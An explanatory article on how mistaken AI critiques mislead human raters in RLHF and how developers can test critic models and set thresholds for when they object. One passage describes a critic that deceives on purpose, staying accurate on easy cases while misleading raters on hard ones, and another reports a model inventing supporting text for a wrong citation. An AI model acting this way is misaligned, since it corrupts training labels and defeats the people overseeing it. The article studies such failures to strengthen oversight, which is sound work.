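# When the AI Critic Is Wrong: How Misleading Critiques Affect Human Raters and the Models They Train

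## How a wrong critique reaches the training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. The people who judge the answers are *raters* (companies also call them annotators, labelers or trainers), and the model being trained is the *policy*. Some developers now assist raters with a second model, the *critic*, which reads the question and the answer and writes a *critique* of alleged flaws in the answer. Critiques are sometimes wrong, and a rater who believes a wrong one may mark down a correct answer or approve a bad one. The mistake then enters the data from which the policy learns.

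### From answer to trained policy

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If several raters have judged the same answer, the developer combines their judgments, perhaps by majority vote. The developer then uses the rankings to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, including those no rater has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring answers more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that companies finishing a modern language model also train it on verifiable rewards, which suit domains where correctness can be checked. Human judgment matters most where no such check exists.

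Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. A comparison may take a rater several minutes, but it yields a single bit of information, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a preference for A has the same effect on training whether the rater read the answer closely or believed a false critique.

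The error can then pass from the reward model to the policy. The reward model scores new answers based on what it has learned, and training shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective and warns of over-optimization, in which a policy's score keeps improving after it has stopped tracking what people wanted. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the preferences without a separate reward model. A wrong label can still affect the policy this way, with one fewer step in between.

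### Why raters get help

Developers added critiques because raters miss flaws, and may miss more of them as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for trainers to spot. Saunders and colleagues warn that if raters do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. Methods for addressing this problem, known as scalable oversight, let people supervise models whose output they cannot fully check alone.

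The case for critiques depends on the idea that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A rater who would otherwise have skipped past line 40 of a program can examine it closely once a critic points to it. The idea is plausible for real flaws but less obviously true of imaginary ones, because to dismiss a false complaint the rater has to establish that the alleged problem never arises, which can take as much knowledge as judging the answer unaided. Saunders and colleagues concede that for some tasks, no form of assistance will be simpler to evaluate than the task itself.

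### One critique, two answers

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists, and the policy's answer uses the expression `[ [] ] * n`. The code looks right, and so does the printed result. But the outer list contains n references to a single inner list, so an item added to the first list appears in all of them. This surprises people often enough that someone reported it as a bug on Python's issue tracker. D'Aprano (2021), in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*, replied that it was not a bug, because multiplying a sequence repeats references to the same item without copying it.

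McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, use this expression as an illustration in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The critique beside it, "This creates multiple references to the same list," is correct and is the kind of help a rater needs.

If the answer is instead `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, it is sound, because Python evaluates the inner brackets on each pass and builds n separate lists. In *Names and values*, an article about making a game board, Batchelder warns programmers that the two forms look very similar. When applied to the sound version, the same critique becomes a *false alarm*, a critique that reports a flaw the answer does not have. Its wording is unchanged, so it sounds just as expert. Saunders and colleagues list the general problem among the limits of their work: misleading critiques of good answers may be indistinguishable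 from good critiques of poor ones.

A rater can settle this case in a minute by running the code, adding an item to one list and looking at the others. Someone rating a summary of a long article or a piece of medical advice has no test that quick. A critic can also know a good rule and still go wrong by applying it where it doesn't hold. Batchelder's correct game board builds each row by multiplying a list that holds a single zero, which is harmless because the number 0 can't be changed in place. A critic that flagged every list multiplication would wrongly flag this code.

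### Four cases and two raters

An answer can be sound or flawed, and a critique of it can be right or wrong. The right critique of a sound answer reports no flaw. A wrong critique of a flawed answer is a *missed flaw*, in which the critic omits the real problem or endorses the answer. The table compares two extreme raters across these cases. The trusting rater always adopts the critic's verdict, and the distrustful rater ignores it.

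| Answer | Critique | Trusting rater | Distrustful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right: reports no flaw | Approves, correctly | Judges alone, and may still suspect a flaw |
| Sound | Wrong: false alarm | Marks down a correct answer | Dismisses the complaint and usually approves |
| Flawed | Right: reports the real flaw | Marks the answer down, correctly | Dismisses the report, and approves unless the flaw is plain |
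| Flawed | Wrong: missed flaw | Approves a flawed answer | Judges alone, and catches the flaw or does not |

The trusting rater's labels are wrong exactly when the critic is wrong. The distrustful rater labels as if there were no critic, so the developer gains nothing from the critic. To do better than both, a rater must accept the real flaw and reject the false alarm, which are hard to tell apart in the list example.

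When several raters share one critic, trusting it can also make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose nine raters each err on a quarter of the answers, independently of one another. A majority vote among them errs on about 5%. If all nine instead rely completely on the same critiques, from a critic that errs on 10%, each rater's error rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the panel's rises from about 5% to 10%, because the raters now make the same errors and voting can't correct them. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. It also makes agreement between raters a less reliable check. Coyne notes that developers use such agreement as a sign that raters' judgments track some real standard, but these nine would agree perfectly even on the answers they get wrong.

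Raters' distrust of a critic often comes from earlier experience. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on a distinction from the study of automation between misuse, which is relying on an aid too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. False alarms often cause disuse. A false alarm can therefore lower a correct answer's rating and also lead the rater to dismiss a real flaw later.

A wrong critique can still lead to the right label. Suppose the answer contains the shared-list bug, but the critic invents some other serious fault. A rater who trusts the critic correctly marks the answer down, but for a false reason, and an audit of the labels alone will not reveal the error. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) guards against a similar coincidence in a method that uses no raters at this step. A strong model revises its answers using a weaker model's critiques, and the method keeps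 a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique gave relevant, useful guidance. The second check is needed because a correct revision alone does not show that the critique led to it. Raters seldom have the known correct answer that the first check requires.

A critic can also mislead raters by reporting nothing, because they can't tell whether there were no problems or the critic missed them. Researchers on automation have long treated such silence as a distinct source of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. People make a *commission error* when they inappropriately follow an aid's directive, and an *omission error* when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and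 in monitoring work. A critique that lists two small faults may likewise lead raters to assume that everything it leaves unmentioned is fine.

### Where wrong critiques come from

In the simplest case, the critic makes an honest mistake. It invents a flaw, as with the sound list above, or gives too much weight to something true but trivial. McAleese and colleagues call these hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and their illustration includes a complaint that the function's name is not very descriptive. A rater who takes a point off for the name produces a worse label even though the complaint is true. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented flaws.

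Other critics are wrong in a consistent direction. For example, they may object more often to short answers or to an unfamiliar programming style. *ACT as Human* (2025), a paper on labeling data with language models, cites evidence that a model that checks answers tends to favor its own. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that new consistent biases in the labels may degrade training.

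A critic's errors do more damage when they are consistent, as the reward model's formula shows. Suppose unaided raters would always prefer a sound answer A to a flawed answer B, and wrong critiques reverse a share f of these choices. The reward model then learns a gap of r(A) − r(B) = ln((1 − f) / f). If f is 0.1 and the reversals are spread evenly, the gap is about 2.2 in favor of the sound answer, so the training signal is weaker but still correct. Suppose instead that the sound answer is short in a ninth of the comparisons, and the critic reverses nine out of ten of those and none of the others. The overall error rate is still one in ten, so it doesn't distinguish this critic from the first, but the gap is now about −2.2 when the sound answer is short, and the policy learns to avoid short, sound answers.

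A critic can also deceive deliberately, arguing for a verdict regardless of the truth by presenting a sound step as an error or keeping quiet about a flaw it has detected. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental setup of this kind called *consultancy*, in which a single assistant argues to a judge for one answer and the experimenters assign it the correct side only half the time. Nobody would deploy a critic with such instructions, but training could push one partway toward the same behavior. Developers may train critics on raters' opinions of critiques, and McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle to validate obscure claims. Such training rewards critiques that raters find convincing, whether or not they are true. A deceptive critic is especially hard to catch by testing, because it could be accurate on easy cases and misleading on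 those the rater cannot check, in which case a good test record would offer little reassurance.

### How a rater goes wrong

Research in psychology and automation describes three biases that can lead a rater to accept a wrong critique. *Anchoring* means that a person's judgment stays too close to the first verdict they saw. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes it as a systematic shift toward the system's predictions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues define *confirmation bias* as the more general tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. This bias can start with the rater instead of the critic, since a rater who already dislikes an answer will be quick to accept a false alarm about it.

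*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* describe outcomes. A rater over-relies when following wrong assistance makes them do worse than they would have done alone, and under-relies when they err even though the assistance was right. The terms correspond to the older terms misuse and disuse, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997.

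Papers count over-reliance in different ways, which changes the figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews a traditional view that anyone who ends up following wrong advice has over-relied. This includes a rater who would have missed the list bug anyway and whose critic missed it too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first decides correctly and then switches to the wrong advice. This stricter count better measures the harm a critic does, because it excludes errors the rater would have made without one. It also requires whoever runs the rating to know what the rater thought before seeing the critique.

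A rater can mislabel an answer from the policy because the answer is misleading or because the rater makes a mistake. Adding a critic introduces another source of error, since a wrong critique can mislead every rater who reads it. The question is how many labeling errors the critic removes, and how many it only replaces with errors caused by its own critiques.

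## Testing the critic on known errors and known-good answers

Before any rater relies on a critic, a developer can measure how often it is wrong by running it on answers whose flaws, if any, are already known. The developer splits each critique into separate claims and checks each claim against the known facts. The overall verdict is graded separately, because a critic can correctly judge an answer to be bad while citing a fault the answer doesn't have.

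### Building the test set

*Planted errors* are flaws that someone puts into an answer on purpose. The tester knows where each one is, so it is easy to check whether the critic found it. *Natural errors* are the policy's own mistakes, which a person caught later. They are more like the errors the critic will encounter in use, but a collection of them leaves out any mistakes nobody noticed. *Clean controls* are correct answers, so any flaw the critic reports in them is a false alarm.

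If a test contains only known errors, a critic that objects to everything will get a perfect score. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo on both buggy and correct code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They took functions that the model had correctly approved and made two new versions of each, one with a bug and one that behaved exactly like the original but looked different, for example because a variable had a new name. GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy Python functions, but it also rejected 36% of the harmless rewrites, so its score on the bugs alone overstates how well it tells good code from bad.

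Models can also show the opposite pattern, rarely raising false alarms but missing about half the flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice a faulty premise in a user's request for a recommendation. It uses 400 pairs of requests, one clean and one faulty, that differ only in the premise. Eleven models wrongly objected to 24 of 4,400 clean requests (0.55%) but detected only 2,176 of the 4,400 faulty ones. These models were checking requests, not answers, so the figures are indirect evidence about critics.

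The score also depends on which errors the tester plants. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven model judges to choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 81% of the time when the error was an invented fact, but only 37% of the time when the bad answer left out an important qualification. The second figure rests on 30 items and its interval runs from 23% to 52%, so the judge may have been no worse than guessing (50%), but it was clearly much weaker on omissions. Scores also fell by up to 40 points when a different model planted the errors, even at the same rated subtlety. Two critics' catch rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test set.

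Averages across subjects can also be misleading. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, giving each the correct answer for reference. The top judges were right on 92–97% of mathematics items but only 76–80% of items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A critic in real use usually has no reference answer, so its accuracy may vary even more between subjects.

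### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

The June 2024 study of CriticGPT by McAleese and colleagues is still a useful example of the procedure, although the critic belongs to the old GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

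A second test set contained natural errors, taken from answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem and given a low score. These errors were less severe on average and easier for people to find, as expected, since a person had already found each one. The natural set was still a useful check on the planted one, because one version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs.

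To grade the critiques, contractors compared four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem? The paper calls a critique that misses none *comprehensive*.
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented problem?
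- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

McAleese and colleagues explain the separate questions with an example. One critique correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while another makes two minor complaints and gets nothing wrong. A single score would hide this difference. However, contractors rate whether a critique contains *at least one* invented problem, so a critique with one false claim can get the same rating as a critique with five. Grading each claim separately avoids this. Contractors also agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about the other questions, so the false-alarm figures are less certain than the catch rates.

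On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. But CriticGPT also invented problems and nitpicked much more often than they did. The 63% figure reflects thoroughness and style as well as accuracy, so it doesn't measure how often the critic was right.

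The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's draft and edited it. Contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, though not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They invented problems more often than people working alone but less often than CriticGPT. So the contractors removed some of CriticGPT's false claims but kept others they probably would not have written themselves.

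Another experiment directly measured whether critiques led people to the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed its tests, without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly, even though the critics had done well on planted bugs in easier problems. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find each pair but generated only one critique per solution, so they suspect that the critics could not spot these bugs.

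### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

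Errors that the critic uncovered may account for only part of the 18-point gap. Some contractors may have yielded to a critique that was wrong, and the two percentages cover different groups of answers, since the 24% covers only those that the critic had flagged. If the critic flags bad answers more often than good ones, even an unaided rater would mark down more than 6% of the flagged group.

How much this selection matters depends on the share of answers the critic flagged, which the paper does not report. Suppose it flagged a quarter of them, including every answer that an unaided rater would have marked down. Unaided raters would then have marked down 6% / 25% = 24% of the flagged answers, and selection alone would explain the whole gap. If the critic flagged half, unaided raters would have marked down at most 12% of the flagged answers, so the critiques would have to account for at least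 12 points, either by revealing real errors or by persuading raters of false ones. Based on the published figures, yielding could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the gap.

A better experiment would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, one with critiques and one without, and have experts check the answers that only the first group marked down. Suppose the assisted group marked down 24% and the unaided group 14%. If experts confirmed a serious problem in seven of the ten extra points, the other three would be raters yielding to false alarms. (These numbers are invented.)

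### When the answer key is wrong

Scoring a critic requires an answer key, and the key can contain errors even when it consists of tests that run the code. Crupi and colleagues found that in 59 of the 460 programming tasks in a published benchmark, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. In nine Java tasks, an empty function passed. In 18 more tasks, a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed. A critic that correctly rejected one of these functions would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

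Outside programming, the answer key usually comes from experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides sets of correct and flawed solutions in fields including medicine, science and programming, with experts' notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. For graduate-level science questions, a model drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, rewrote many of them to fool even a non-expert with internet access. For each medical question, two clinicians gave their own answers and reviewed an answer by GPT-4, spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

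Even so, on 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their results. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the set less useful for testing a critic, because it removes the disputed cases, where raters will have the most trouble checking a critique.

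Experts' judgments may also shift with what they have heard about the model. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, agreed with the model on 69% of the questions before the warning and 58% after it. The other clinicians, who shared the second review between them, showed no such drop. The earlier and later questions were different, so the warning may not have caused the drop, but the possibility that it did is a good reason to keep such information from the people who prepare the answer key.

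The most common problem may be a key that lists only one of an answer's errors. Selvam and Ghosh examined this problem in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (July 2026). They altered one fact in a set of source passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then checked the answers against the original passages. The automatic key recorded only whether an answer repeated the altered fact, so any flag on an answer that did not repeat it counted as a false alarm.

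A human reviewer checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none as false. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error. In two the answer key was wrong, and one was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the altered claim about the SEC, the US securities regulator, but linked recent SEC changes to a lease-accounting rule. The judge was right to object, because the source credits that rule to a different body.

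The judges may still raise some false alarms. By a common rule of thumb, when something happens in none of n cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 12% here. One person did the reviewing, and the sample deliberately covered particular kinds of answers, so we can't use it to estimate how often judges raise false alarms in general. But the result does show that a raw false-alarm count can be badly wrong. The key was also wrong about some of the flaws the judges appeared to miss. The reviewer examined nine of these, and only six were real.

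A tester can get around this by having experts check every part of the clean controls, but that is slow. The tester can instead send each apparent false alarm to someone who doesn't know which error the tester planted, and have them decide whether the critic's claim is true. That person should have more time and better tools than an ordinary rater. Otherwise a persuasive false claim could fool them too, and the test would record it as a real error.

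### Right verdict, wrong reason

When a critic invents a fault in an answer that contains a different, real error, a rater who trusts the critic will still correctly reject the answer. But a rater who checks the claim and finds it false may wrongly approve the answer. A test should therefore record whether the critic named the actual error, as well as whether its verdict was right.

In a later version of the *FindTheFlaws* paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) scored these two abilities separately for models including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best model's result on each. The verdict score is an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages.

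| Task | Best verdict score | Best model names the actual error | Human experts name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers to hard medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Judge solutions to graduate science questions | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Judge arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Find the fault in an argument that reaches the right verdict | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

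The last row is the hardest case for both models and people, because faults are easy to overlook in an argument that reaches the right conclusion. Flawed arguments for correct conclusions are also common. Recchia and colleagues had programmers review 648 arguments that GPT-4 had written for the correct verdict on a program, and the programmers found problems in 323 of them.

In an example from *Judging the Justification* (2026), two model judgments correctly ranked one answer above another that had reached a false result, "about 5 minutes", through a conversion error. One judgment identified the error. The other called this false result factually correct and favored the right answer mainly for its presentation. The same reasoning would probably lead to the wrong verdict on a pair where the wrong answer was better presented.

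Some recent tests score critics more strictly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether model judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names the right document and gives the right reason. On correct answers, the study keeps one count of false alarms about documents being replaced or not yet published, and another of complaints of any kind. A reply that the scoring program cannot read counts against the judge.

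Li and colleagues report the share of all items on which a judge both chose correctly and gave an explanation that supported the choice. On a subset of hard items, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's correct choices came with a supporting explanation, but the model chose correctly so rarely that it did both on only 20% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both on 77%.

In many of these studies, another model decides whether an explanation names the right error, so that model needs testing too. Li and colleagues compared theirs with a human annotator on 120 explanations. The model and the annotator agreed on 92% of them. In every disagreement, the annotator accepted an explanation that the model rejected, so the reported scores are probably a little too low. However, the annotator could see the model's decisions, which may have raised the agreement.

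### Why models reject correct code

Some kinds of false alarm are much easier for a rater to dismiss than others. Crupi and colleagues examined 15 rejections of correct code by each of eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-turbo. In 33% of cases, the model criticized statements that did not appear in the code or complained that the code lacked something it contained. In another 19%, the model misunderstood what the code did. Less often, it complained about something other than correctness, such as speed. In a few cases, the model was right and the tests were wrong.

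A rater can dismiss a false complaint about a missing line by finding the line. Misreadings of the code are harder to dismiss, because the rater has to work out what the code does and then decide whether to trust their own reading or the critic's. Developers can therefore judge the likely damage better from a test report that counts these errors separately than from a single total.

A critic's error rate also depends on its prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that five models frequently rejected correct code, and that asking for an explanation and a proposed fix could make this much worse, though it also led them to approve less faulty code. Because critics have to explain their verdicts, their false-alarm rates may be higher than tests that ask only for a verdict suggest. Developers should test a critic with the exact prompt they plan to use. The same paper proposes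 checking a critic's complaint by running the original code and the suggested fix on additional tests. If the original already behaves correctly, the complaint was probably a false alarm. This check only works for answers that a computer can run.

### What newer models change

The older results, from models such as GPT-4-turbo, probably overstate how often a current critic invents flaws. In tests by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of correct Java functions and 54% of correct Python functions. The results on the 25 disputed cases from July 2026 were very different, although those judges had the source text, which makes checking easier. The 2026 results on code review show that critics still wrongly reject correct work, and how often they do so seems to depend heavily on the task and the prompt.

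Better critics also make the answer key harder to produce. The best model in the *FindTheFlaws* tests named the actual error in medical answers more than twice as often as a single clinician did. When such a critic disagrees with one expert, that expert can't reliably tell who is right. Several experts then need to review each disputed claim, and they need to see the critic's argument without simply accepting it.

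Critics still often miss flaws, and they sometimes invent evidence to support a flawed answer. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, the judges flagged 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated the altered fact and missed the rest. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 would notice legal citations with a wrong page number. In several failures, the model approved the citation and claimed that the cited page contained specific supporting text that was not there. Such an endorsement gives a rater a reason to skip the check that would have revealed the error.

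### What a critic's test report should contain

The share of flagged answers that are really flawed depends not only on the critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate, but also on how many answers are flawed overall. If a share p of all answers is flawed, and the critic flags a share c of flawed answers and a share a of sound ones, then the share of flagged answers that are flawed is pc / (pc + (1 − p)a). If c = 80% and a = 10%, 89% of the critic's flags are right on a test set where half the answers are flawed. If only a tenth of the answers in real use are flawed, the figure drops to 47%.

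A developer deciding whether to show a critic to raters therefore needs at least these numbers:

- the number of planted errors, natural errors and clean controls, with the critic's version and prompt, and who or what planted the errors
- the catch rate for planted and natural errors separately, by type of error and by subject, counting only critiques that name the actual error
- the share of right verdicts that rest on a wrong reason
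- the share of flawed answers that the critic endorses without any objection
- the share of clean controls with at least one false alarm, and the average number of false claims per critique
- the rate of nitpicks, separate from invented flaws
- the causes of the false alarms, such as invented statements and misreadings
- the number of apparent false alarms that reviewers examined, and how many proved to be real errors, mistakes in the key or unclear
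- agreement between graders on each question
- error rates for short and long answers, and for common and unusual styles, to reveal consistent bias
- the estimated share of flawed answers in real use, and the share of flags that would then be right
- a margin of error for every rate: even a critic with no false alarms on 100 clean controls could have a true rate of about 3%

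## Deciding when the critic should speak

A critic can do well on a test set and still be wrong most of the times it objects, because its flags are less often right when flawed answers are rare. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 10% of them are flawed. The critic catches 80% of the flawed answers but also flags 15% of the sound ones. It raises 80 true flags and 135 false ones, so only 37% of its flags are right. If only 1% of the answers were flawed, about 5% of its flags would be right.

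| Flawed answers per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 75 | 84% | 19% |
| 100 | 80 | 135 | 37% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 8 | about 149 | 5% | 0.2% |

Each row applies a different policy to the same critic. In the middle row, a rater who believed every flag would mislabel 155 of the 1,000 answers (135 sound answers with false flags and 20 flawed answers the critic missed). A rater who approved everything without reading it would mislabel only 100. If both kinds of error matter equally, believing every flag produces fewer errors than approving everything only when more than half of the flags are right.

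Training pushes the policy toward the bottom row, where few answers are flawed. When Saunders and colleagues had people judge summaries written by models of different strengths, people found something to criticize in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the strongest models'. If a critic catches 80% of flaws and half its flags must be right, it can flag at most 8.9% of sound answers when 10% of answers are flawed, but only 0.8% when 1% are. The critic may also catch a smaller share of flaws as the policy improves, because stronger models' flawed summaries were harder to critique.

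The same arithmetic applies to current critics. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed changes (patches) to Django, a Python web framework, and accept or reject each one. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the models rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. By the researchers' count, stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass a standard benchmark. If that share of patches were wrong, about 65% of Opus 5.5's rejections at medium effort would be right, and about 27% of the smaller Haiku 5.5's. The Opus figure is based on two false alarms among 35 correct patches. That result is also consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of 19%, which would lower the 65% to 36%.

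Most of these false alarms described real defects. Of 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a defect that Django's official fix shares, five described a defect outside the task, and only one described a defect that does not occur. Models classified the rejections, and no person checked the results. The reviewers also named the defect in 111 of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, since the task did not clearly require everything the tests checked. Finding a flaw and deciding whether to object to it are separate steps, so a developer can adjust when the critic objects without having to make it better at finding flaws.

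### Forced and optional critiques

The most basic choice is whether the critic must always produce a complaint. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write one even when the answer was perfect. If raters saw every such critique, the critic would object to all 900 sound answers in the example, and at most 10% of its objections could be right. Forced critiques are useful when raters are looking for as many faults as possible, but not when they take the existence of a critique as evidence of a flaw. Saunders and colleagues asked their raters to find as many faults as possible and showed them up to eight critiques of each summary.

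To make critiques optional, a developer can first ask the model whether the answer contains any flaw. Saunders and colleagues use the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" to compute a *critiqueability score*, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). The developer requests a critique only when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more false alarms but also suppresses more critiques that would have identified real flaws.

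A *helpfulness score* is calculated with the same formula after the critic has written its critique, and estimates whether that critique is valid and useful. It can catch a bad critique that the critiqueability score would let through. Suppose an answer contains the shared-list bug, but the critic objects to a correct line instead. An accurate critiqueability score would be high because the answer deserves a critique, but an accurate helpfulness score would be low. Saunders and colleagues used helpfulness scores to sort the critiques and displayed them to raters. A developer could instead hide every critique below a cutoff.

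Both scores can be wrong, and a strict cutoff can discard a correct critique. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Using the prediction to decide when to request a critique could therefore have suppressed many true reports. Scoring the critique itself looks more promising. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques its reward model scored highly, it found more problems and fewer invented ones.

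Developers can also build the threshold into the critic's training. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to monitor an AI agent for deception. A separate verifier checks each of the monitor's claims before it counts. The monitor gains a point for a supported accusation, gets zero for correctly reporting nothing, and loses a point for a false accusation or a missed deception.

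This rule implies a threshold for when a critic should object. Let p be the probability that the answer is flawed, and suppose the critic would name any flaw correctly. An objection earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, while silence earns −p, so objecting scores higher when p exceeds 1/3. The threshold would be 1/2 if missing a flaw carried no penalty, and 1/5 if the penalty were three points. The developer's choice of penalties therefore affects how often the critic objects.

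### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, a critique with two claims would have a 19% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a critique with five would have a 41% chance.

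To control this trade-off without retraining CriticGPT, the team used a procedure called *Force Sampling Beam Search*. CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. The search builds them in these steps:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a highlight, so the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four versions.
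2. A reward model, trained to predict contractors' overall rankings of critiques, scores the four versions. The program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of the two, deletes any last paragraph without a highlight, and inserts a new highlight marker. It samples four continuations of each, making eight longer critiques.
4. The program again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds. The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
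5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest total of reward score + length bonus × number of highlights.

Suppose, using invented scores, that a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights scores 0.4. With no length bonus, the short critique ranks higher. With a bonus of 0.3 per highlight, the long one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The team tried four bonus values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. The standard version of CriticGPT used the value that averaged four.

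On natural errors, the longer critiques from these settings were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. These results come from contractors' comparisons between critiques, so they rank the settings but don't show what share of the claims were false. The quality of the underlying critic also mattered, as the same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never as precise as CriticGPT's. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off than any model did alone.

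McAleese and colleagues do not know which point on the curve is best for training a policy. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a policy on each set, which they considered too expensive. A developer could spend less by having raters label the same answers at two settings and comparing both sets of labels with experts' verdicts. That would show which setting gives more accurate labels, but not which trains the better policy.

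The search also has no setting that lets the critic say nothing. All 28 critiques start from a forced highlight, so a developer who wants the critic to stay silent on sound answers needs to add one of the scores described earlier.

### A flood of flags in education

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, ran into the base-rate problem in production. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the company's evaluators, model judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. The evaluators flag answers for human analysts, who decide whether the product needs a change.

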